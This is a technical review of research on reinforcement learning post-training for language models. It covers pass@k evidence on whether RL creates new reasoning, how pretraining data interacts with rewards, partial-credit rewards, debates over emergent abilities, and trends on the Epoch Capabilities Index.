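If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, its results depend heavily on earlier training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods do only this. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about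 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, if training changes the model's success rate per attempt from 30% to 90% on one problem and from 1% to 0% on another, average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

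Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The pattern was the same for code, where programs rarely pass a full set of tests by accident. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. By contrast, a student model distilled from DeepSeek R1's solutions outperformed its base model at both small and large k, so the new data had widened the range of problems it could solve.

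A language model gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. In these findings, "already in the base model" must therefore mean "likely enough to appear in a few hundred or thousand attempts".

The opposing evidence comes mainly from tasks that base models do badly on. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL, an experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning, extended what a model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles. Yuan and others taught models functions such as f and g separately and withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning then taught the models combinations they had not practised, and the skill carried over to new settings.

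Yuan's group started from a model with ordinary pretraining, which may have contained similar combinations. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings. One rule lets the model shorten "ae" to "c" and another lets it shorten "bc" to "a", so it can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". Pretraining contained only single rewrites.

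During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for reaching a target symbol within 256 tokens. Writing out every rewrite would exceed this limit on the harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest test sets with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems from both sets within 16 attempts, mostly using valid shortcuts.

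Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on successful attempts, as in the self-training loop. The model improved faster at first, then levelled off. It also learned to repeat the invalid rewrites in successful solutions. GRPO, by contrast, makes a step less likely if it is more common in failed attempts at the same problem than in successful ones.

A repeat of the experiment tested Qwen3-4B, a model with ordinary pretraining, on simplifying logic circuits. The test had four sets of 40 problems that were too long to solve step by step. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in the four sets within 16 attempts.

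The starting models knew the individual steps and might have solved many of the same problems with a higher token limit. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can combine known steps into shorter methods, which is more than Yue and colleagues found, but not that it can teach a model a new step.

### Models with a known training history

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what data each model had trained on. For each problem, a program creates a network of quantities, some given and others calculated from them, and then words it as a story, for example about animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The researchers measured difficulty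 by the number of operations a problem requires. They could check each step of a solution against the network, and they counted the solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it on 200,000 samples with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches the results on ordinary benchmarks. On longer test problems, training with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points.

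The researchers use "edge of competence" for problems that the model usually fails but solves in some of many attempts. These problems suit GRPO, which learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. With six attempts per problem, the chance of such a group is 0.6% when the model's success rate is 0.1%, 74% when it is 20%, and 6% when it is 99%.

The second experiment varied the pretraining data and kept reinforcement learning the same. The models saw problems with up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at all lengths. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill didn't carry over to it. With at least 1%, pass@128 rose by up to 60 points, and performance improved even on problems with 20 operations. One per cent of 10 billion tokens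 is about 100 million tokens, so the necessary exposure is small only relative to the whole corpus.

The third experiment divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, and both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The researchers estimate that reinforcement learning on one problem with six attempts takes as much computation as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. Using 80% of the computation for reinforcement learning worked well on these problems, while using only 20% gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

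Zhang and colleagues added step checks to the reward. One version gave 80% of the weight to correct steps and 20% to the answer. A stricter version rewarded a correct answer only if all the steps were right. Step checks raised pass@1 on the longest problems by 4 to 5 points.

Only one of the four experiments comes close to testing an interaction:

| Result | What the researchers varied | Evidence of an interaction? |
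|---|---|---|
| Up to 42 points at the edge of competence | Difficulty of the problems in reinforcement learning | No, pretraining stayed the same |
| At least 1% exposure needed | Pretraining data, with the same reinforcement learning | Yes, the gain from reinforcement learning depends on the data |
| 10.8 points from adding mid-training | Division of a fixed budget | No, separate gains could add up to this |
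| 4 to 5 points from step checks | The reward | No, this compares two rewards |

The mid-training result could occur without an interaction between the techniques, because most techniques have diminishing returns. Suppose mid-training and reinforcement learning each add 20 × √s points, where s is the technique's share of the budget, and neither affects the other. Spending everything on one adds 20 points, while an even split adds about 14 from each, or 28 in total. To detect an interaction, the researchers would also have to test each technique alone on half the budget.

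Part of the gain from step checks comes from how the test is scored. A solution counts only if its steps are correct, and a model trained on answer rewards alone was not rewarded for correct steps. The checks also came from the program that generated the problems, so they were more reliable than a learned grader's scores.

### Crossing data with rewards

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, provide a clearer case of interaction. They used arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, replaced by symbols in a random order. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. Working forward suits the first kind and working backward suits the second. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on solutions with 2 to 5 steps in one style or both, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems with 6 to 9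 steps. Accuracy on the longer problems was:

| Solutions in the fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Both styles | 47.0 | 95.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on the mixture scored 10 points lower than the one trained on forward solutions alone, but afterwards it scored 37 points higher. Because the effect changed direction, this is an interaction whatever scale is used for the scores. The model trained on the mixture initially chose a style at random and was often wrong. Reinforcement learning taught it within about 40 steps which style to use for which problem. The models trained on one style never developed the other, so they had no choice to learn.

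Problem difficulty also mattered. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on short problems instead, the mixed model reached only 60.0 on the long ones, and the other two models got slightly worse.

Qu tested whether models can combine two skills that they have already mastered. The operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned F and G separately with near-perfect accuracy. Some copies also saw 100 examples of mixed sequences. The share of attempts that solved new mixed sequences was:

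| Model | Separate skills only | With 100 mixed examples | With reinforcement learning | With both | Interaction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 45.2 | +38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 31.1 | +26.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 54.8 | 47.6 | 97.9 | −4.5 |

Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models until the mixed examples led to occasional successes. Gemma improved without those examples because it already had rare successes to learn from. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Gemma's gain from the two techniques together was nearly the sum of its gains from each alone, although a score of 98% left little room for a larger gain.

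Gemma may also help explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Yuan's group found that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no improvement on problems with several parts unless the fine-tuning data included two-part examples. The starting models may have differed in how often they found a correct combination by chance.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found larger gains from the same kind of preparation when it tested models on chains of four string functions. Models that first trained on combinations reached about 40% to 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50% to 61%. Models that had reinforcement learning without this preparation stayed below 3%, even with twice as many tokens.

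Models show a similar gap in mathematics between using skills separately and combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on individual skills but usually failed problems that required two of them. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on problems made by joining two existing ones, so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

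### Partial credit when success is rare

Mixed examples help by making a first success more likely. A dense reward addresses the same problem by giving credit before the first success. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches by fine-tuning models to make a chosen output more or less likely, then running reinforcement learning with either a sparse or a dense reward.

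One of the target outputs was a line from a film. When only the exact words earned a reward, Qwen2-7B's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the line at the start, stayed at 0%. When the reward instead grew as the text got closer to the line, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%.

The other output was a correct solution to one problem from AIME 2025. The dense reward gave partial credit for five intermediate results, with another language model as the judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem at these rates:

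| Reward | Solution made more likely | Unchanged model | Solution suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

A higher starting probability and the sparse reward reinforced each other, with an interaction of about +53 points that is also positive in log-odds. Under the dense reward, the higher starting probability did not help further. Better data and partial credit can therefore substitute for each other when the obstacle is a lack of early successes.

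The suppressed model shows a limit of partial credit. Its average dense reward climbed to about 0.6, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer who watched only the reward, but it never solved the problem in 128 test attempts. It recovered some of the intermediate results without connecting them to the right answer.

The results from Clay and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a good dense reward can teach behaviour a base model almost never shows. The unchanged model, with a success rate of 3.9% on the AIME problem, would have about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count it as a problem the model can already solve. The dense reward didn't produce any correct answers where the initial success rate on this problem was 0%. The models were also trained and tested on the same problem, so the experiment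 provides little evidence about new ones.

### Qwen, Llama and random rewards

Evidence from larger open models is less direct, because their developers rarely disclose all their training data. Qwen models gain much more than Llama models from the same kind of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to mid-training, citing an experiment by Wang and others in which Llama models responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models after training on structured reasoning text.

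Work by Gandhi and others, which Qu summarises, suggests that models improve more under reinforcement learning when they check their work, backtrack, set subgoals and reason backward from the goal. Further pretraining on text rich in these habits enabled a model that had stopped improving to keep improving. If a model never checks its work, none of its attempts succeed by catching a mistake, so the reward cannot strengthen that behaviour.

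On this view, developers should judge mid-training by what the model can learn afterwards. Qu also cites experiments by Kang and others in which models with higher scores after fine-tuning were sometimes weaker after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at a large k predicted the final result better than the score after fine-tuning did.

Contamination is a rival explanation. Qwen's training text may have included benchmark problems and their answers, in which case reinforcement learning might only make the model recall them more reliably. Llama would then lag because it had seen fewer of them. Llama's improvement after mid-training doesn't rule out contamination, since a mid-training corpus can contain the same problems. Tests on problems written after the data was collected, or on old problems with new numbers, could help separate reasoning from recall.

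In earlier experiments, another team found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, which were unrelated to whether an answer was correct. These rewards contained no information about mathematics, so any improvement had to come from something the models had already learned, whether a skill or a remembered answer.

Clay and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only for a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, the model barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. They also trained a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 with random rewards. After about 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. With the varied prompts, all three scores collapsed.

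One proposed explanation is that random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to write, which helps if those answers are usually right. This doesn't fit Olmo 3 well, because it already answered 86% of the GSM8K questions correctly and still got much worse when trained with random rewards. The explanation also doesn't show why common answers would be strengthened, since they receive low random rewards as often as high ones and the effects cancel out on average. Some other part of the algorithm, such as the limit on the size of each update, may favour common answers.

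If a Qwen model improves after reinforcement learning with a new reward, that is only weak evidence that the reward works. Researchers can get stronger evidence by comparing against a run with random rewards and testing the new reward on a second family of models.

Contamination is much less likely to explain the results on generated tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept the data for each training stage separate, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced ordinary numbers with scrambled symbols. These experiments show that data and rewards can reinforce each other without leaked answers. But the models had at most about 2 billion parameters and the tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

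### What data supplies and what rewards do with it

Qu turns these findings into a procedure for deciding what a model needs. A developer first measures how often the model produces a complete solution in many attempts, and then tests each step separately, with the earlier results provided:

| Individual steps | Complete solutions | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Appear in some attempts | Reinforcement learning with answer rewards |
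| Reliable | Almost never appear | Examples of combined steps, easier problems or partial credit |
| Unreliable | Almost never appear | Mid-training, fine-tuning or distillation that teaches the missing steps |

Another test is to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and see whether it can finish. If its success rate rises sharply, it probably has the necessary skills but has trouble combining them. Tests of single steps can mislead, though. In Qu's experiments, the models trained on G only in mixed sequences almost always failed to apply it by itself, yet they used it correctly in some longer solutions.

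Synthetic data and distillation give a model facts, operations and ways of solving problems. Writing out a chain of thought lets the model use the result of one operation in the next. Rewarding correct answers reinforces the approaches that work and can teach the model to combine known steps into longer solutions. Rewarding individual steps helps when the model produces complete solutions too rarely to learn from them.

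The arrangement of the data matters as well as its content. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two versions of their string-rewriting model on data with the same share of shortening steps, but these steps followed one another more often in the first version's data. Reinforcement learning produced many more shortcuts in that version, because it had already been trained on short sequences of the steps it needed to combine.

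## Why performance sometimes jumps

A model can go from failing every attempt at a kind of problem to solving nearly all of them when developers supply something it lacked, such as a few examples of combined steps. A score can also jump even though the model is improving steadily. When scores are averaged across many problems, a smooth trend can hide abrupt changes on individual ones.

### Abilities that appear only in large models

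A model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared models of different sizes and found that scores on some tasks instead stayed near chance while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose steeply. They called such abilities emergent.

| Task | Where models fail | Where models succeed |
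|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 versions below 13 billion weights | 13 billion weights, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| MMLU exam | About 10^22 FLOP or less | 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | GPT-3 and Chinchilla, up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP | PaLM, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

After GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame and suggested training a different kind of model. PaLM, which had the same basic design but was trained with far more compute, later did better than chance. If developers can't predict such abilities from smaller models, they don't know what their next model will be able to do.

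Even in 2022, the model size needed for an ability wasn't fixed. Chains of thought helped only very large models solve word problems, but writing out the steps helped a fine-tuned model with only 40 million weights do eight-digit addition. Better training data can also reduce the size needed.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. Suppose an answer counts only if all of its L parts are right, and the model gets each part right with probability a, independently of the others. It then succeeds with probability a^L, the same formula that Li and colleagues fitted to word problems. For a problem with 20 steps, this gives:

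| Accuracy per step | Correct steps on average | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

If a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model must get all of them right, raising its per-step accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 gives it two more correct steps per problem on average, but its score rises only from 0.08% to about 1%. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 adds slightly fewer than two correct steps, yet the score rises by 70 points. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model that solves 0.08% of problems will usually score zero on a test with 100 of them.

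Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on adding four-digit numbers. When they required an exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact matches.

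"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that two measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the correct option has the highest probability. The multiple-choice score can jump even though the answer has just one part. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.24 on many questions and a wrong option 0.26, a small improvement turns all those failures into successes at once.

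Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, the probability they gave the right answer rose steadily while their scores stayed flat. But they thought the scoring method was an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because it didn't predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes that when an item requires k correct fields, success becomes visible at k^(1/α) times the scale needed for one field. The formula follows if the error on each field shrinks in proportion to scale^(−α). With α = 0.5, an item with four fields needs 16 times the scale of an item with one. In the paper's experiments with trained models, scores on items with several fields jumped, while scores on single-field items rose gradually.

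A steep rise in fully correct answers still matters to users, since a program with one wrong line may be useless. Under the scoring explanation, the model itself didn't change abruptly, but this explanation doesn't cover every case. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out emergent abilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes their claim that the jumps "evaporate" under other measures. It also objects that their BIG-Bench analysis counted a rise as emergent only if it passed a very strict threshold.

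### Thresholds on continuous measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

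For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct option. This probability can rise gradually, yet it stayed flat until the loss reached a similar threshold. The question format doesn't explain the result either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice questions, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams are harder than RACE.

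A third measure, the Brier score, improved before the threshold as well as after it. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But a model can halve its score just by becoming less confident, without any new knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The same problem weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which jumps by Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they switched from multiple-choice scores to the Brier score.

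Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually. Someone extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the improvement.

Chance can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. On some tasks, the results formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, and larger models were more likely to succeed. Suppose successful runs score 95, failed runs score 5, and the share of successful runs is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four model sizes. The average score rises evenly, from 23 to 41, 59 and 77. A developer who trains one model of each size might instead see scores of 5, 5, 95 and 95.

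Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they measured loss, so the difference between successful and failed runs doesn't come from how the runs were scored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, citing sharp changes in continuous measures within single training runs.

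### An abrupt change inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces such jumps to the attention patterns a model learns. The study used Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size. In one test, the prompt counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, so the next token should be 9. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of a run, then rose sharply from one saved version of the model to the next. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, and for most of it the saved versions were 1,000 steps apart.

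The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. Before the jump, certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look up earlier tokens, spread their attention almost evenly. At the jump, some began to attend to the previous token and others to the place in the earlier sequence that the model needed to copy.

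Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these patterns caused the improvement by copying the patterns of 16 heads into the version saved before the jump. This recovered most of the improvement without further training. The models are tiny by current standards, and the main tests used a single prompt for each ability, but the result shows that a real change inside a model can be abrupt.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) offers weaker evidence. Hong and Hong trained one model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare letter by letter. They found a sudden transition in statistics such as the number of correct words, but not in the loss. A word is correct only if all its letters are, so the a^L effect could have produced the jump.

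### From zero to nearly 100%

Some of the clearest jumps come from reinforcement learning. In September 2025, *RL Grokking Recipe* introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems that test whether a model can learn to solve problems it always failed before. Some of the problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and in one family of puzzles the model's program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented the puzzles and the programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining.

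Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 742 puzzles, using three different rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Improvement stalls after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions |
| Share of tests passed at first, then 1 or 0 | Under 1% complete solutions for about 450 more steps, then an abrupt rise to nearly 100% |

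The first reward failed because every attempt in every group scored zero. The second gave partial credit for passing tests and didn't grade the model's reasoning steps. Partial credit can lead a model away from a full solution. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test where accepting is correct, without reading the tape. The combination worked because the first phase produced occasional complete solutions. Each training step included 768 attempts, so even a 0.2% success rate would yield one or two of them per step.

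The same pattern appeared in a second puzzle family, in a 14-billion-parameter model, and in problems that ask for a program to simulate bouncing balls. The 4-billion-parameter model could already solve a few of the ball problems, so its training used only the all-or-nothing reward. The model's score still stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70%.

Partial credit didn't always get training started. With a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution. Easier puzzles could replace the first phase, but only if they required a similar method. Practice matching colour patterns prepared the model for the tape puzzles, but practice reading colours as binary digits, which was about as difficult, did not.

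The researchers also tried to shorten the flat stretch. Mixing earlier successes back into training made the jump happen sooner, but the model then improved more slowly. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the jump happen sooner, but made training less stable.

After training on basic ball simulations, the model solved the following shares of new problems:

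| New problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| Same kind, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same kind, easy level | 50–75% |
| Same kind, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same kind, hard level | Under 10% |
| Two practised features combined | 60–70% |
| A new kind of motion, such as a path that repeats exactly | Near zero |

*RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the good results on combinations to the programs' structure, since code for one feature can often simply be joined to code for another. Training hardly helped with the repeating paths, which required a different approach.

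### A long wait before the rise

A simple illustrative calculation, not taken from any of these papers, can explain why the flat stretch lasts so long. It uses a model with one adjustable weight w, which sets the model's chance of solving a problem to p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. In a large group, GRPO gives each success an advantage of (1 − p)/s and each failure an advantage of −p/s, where s = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the rewards.

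Raising w increases the log probability of a success at the rate 1 − p and lowers that of a failure at the rate p. The average push on w is therefore

p × (1 − p)/s × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p/s × p = p(1 − p)/s = √(p(1 − p)).

Each small change in w changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the success rate rises at the speed

dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^1.5.

In arbitrary units of training time, this gives:

| Rise in success rate | Time needed |
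|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 43.5 |
| 1% to 10% | 14.4 |
| 10% to 90% | 10.7 |
| 90% to 99% | 14.4 |

The success rate takes about four times as long to rise from 0.1% to 1% as from 10% to 90%, though the first rise is almost invisible on an ordinary graph. If the rate is exactly zero, it never rises. A warm-up that lifts the rate from 0.1% to 1% removes more than half of the time needed to reach 99%.

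*RL Grokking Recipe* describes the jump as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. The calculation shows that a curve of this shape doesn't require a sudden discovery, because p changes smoothly. The model may have been improving for hundreds of steps while its score looked flat. A graph of log-odds would show some of that progress, but the stretch from 10% to 90% would still be nearly eight times as fast as the first stretch, so the acceleration is real.

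Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the wait. Without it, the exponent would be 2 instead of 1.5, and the first stretch would take 34 times as long as the rise from 10% to 90%. Small groups lengthen the wait. With 16 attempts per group and a success rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no success, and the average push is about an eighth as strong as the formula predicts. A real model has billions of weights, and practice on one problem can help with others, so the calculation explains the shape of the curve but can't predict when a jump will come.

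### Smooth averages over many problems

Large training runs on varied problems often show no jumps at all. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single processor, mainly on mathematics problems. They described the success rate on held-out problems with a smooth S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

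where C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B the steepness. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well.

These predictable curves can occur even when performance on individual problems jumps. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems, and the model goes from never solving each problem to always solving it within 20 training steps. If these jumps are spread evenly over 2,000 steps, the average score grows by about one point every 20 steps. But if 300 of the problems depend on the same skill and the model learns them together, the average jumps by 30 points. The puzzles in one DELTA family resemble the second case, because nearly the same program solves all of them.

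Baherwani and colleagues observed staggered jumps in an artificial task. A small transformer had to compute 16 output bits, each from a different set of three input bits. The loss on each output bit fell abruptly at its own time, as the model learned where to look for the inputs. With only 16 such drops, the total loss still had visible steps, but thousands of them could merge into a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis by Michaud and others, that language modelling consists of many separate subtasks and larger models learn more of them. Testing whether the curves that Khatri and colleagues measured contain hidden jumps of this kind would require a separate curve for each problem.

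Training on a mixed set of problems can also prevent a jump. If the 742 tape puzzles were in a pool of 50,000 problems, a training step of 48 problems would include fewer than one puzzle on average. The model would then need about 30,000 steps to get as much practice on the puzzles as it had in the 450 flat steps, unless the other problems taught it something that helped with them. *RL Grokking Recipe* therefore recommends tracking the hardest problems separately. A developer can use the average curve to forecast the average score, but not to predict which unsolved problems the model will learn to solve.

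### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

The best-known claim that a reasoning model changed suddenly is based partly on one solution. *DeepSeek-R1* shows an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on an equation with nested square roots. Partway through, the model wrote "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", then began rechecking its steps. The DeepSeek team saw this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its approach without instruction, and linked it to a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training.

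One solution can't show when the habit began or whether it improved the model's results. The paper's word counts are better evidence. They show that "wait" was rare early in training and became much more common after about step 8,000. But at step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that accuracy and solution length jumped as a result. The longer limit may also have contributed to the increase in "wait", since a model with more room can check its work more often.

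The habit of self-reflection also existed before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled answers from R1-Zero's base model and found that it already wrote passages of self-reflection, some containing the word "aha". Reinforcement learning could therefore make an existing habit more common.

Such an increase can look sudden even if training favours the habit at a constant rate. Suppose 1% of attempts include a second check, and training multiplies the odds of a check by the same factor at every step. The share then takes about as long to rise from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%, but the second rise is much easier to notice. A model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake, so counting that word doesn't measure how much the checks contributed to R1-Zero's higher scores. Researchers could estimate their contribution by preventing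 the trained model from checking its work and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

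## How much of recent progress these techniques explain

Frontier models improved faster after 2024 than before, and the change came around the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Few benchmarks can measure progress over several years, because models soon get nearly every question right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which says that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, but finds that the results appear consistent with expert assessments.

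### Record scores before and after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. The record score on the index rose at these rates:

| Period | First and last record | Gain in points | Length | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 3.8 | 464 days | 3 |
| June to December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0), o1 (142.7) | 12.7 | 180 days | 26 |
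| December 2024 to September 2026 | o1 (142.7), GPT-6 Astra (166) | 23.3 | About 625 days | 14 |

The last score is from *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) and comes from a later edition of the index. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores about a point higher in that edition than in the earlier one. Within the earlier edition, the pace from o1 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 13.4 points a year, so the change of edition makes little difference.

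The pace before o1 is much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is consistent with anything from no progress to about 7 points a year. The estimate also depends on the choice of endpoints. A straight line fitted to all ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year instead of 3.

The line is steeper because models without reasoning training also began to improve faster. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5, the highest score among these models rose by 7.6 points in 252 days, or about 11 points a year. Long chains of thought can't directly explain this, although developers may have trained some of these models on text from reasoning models.

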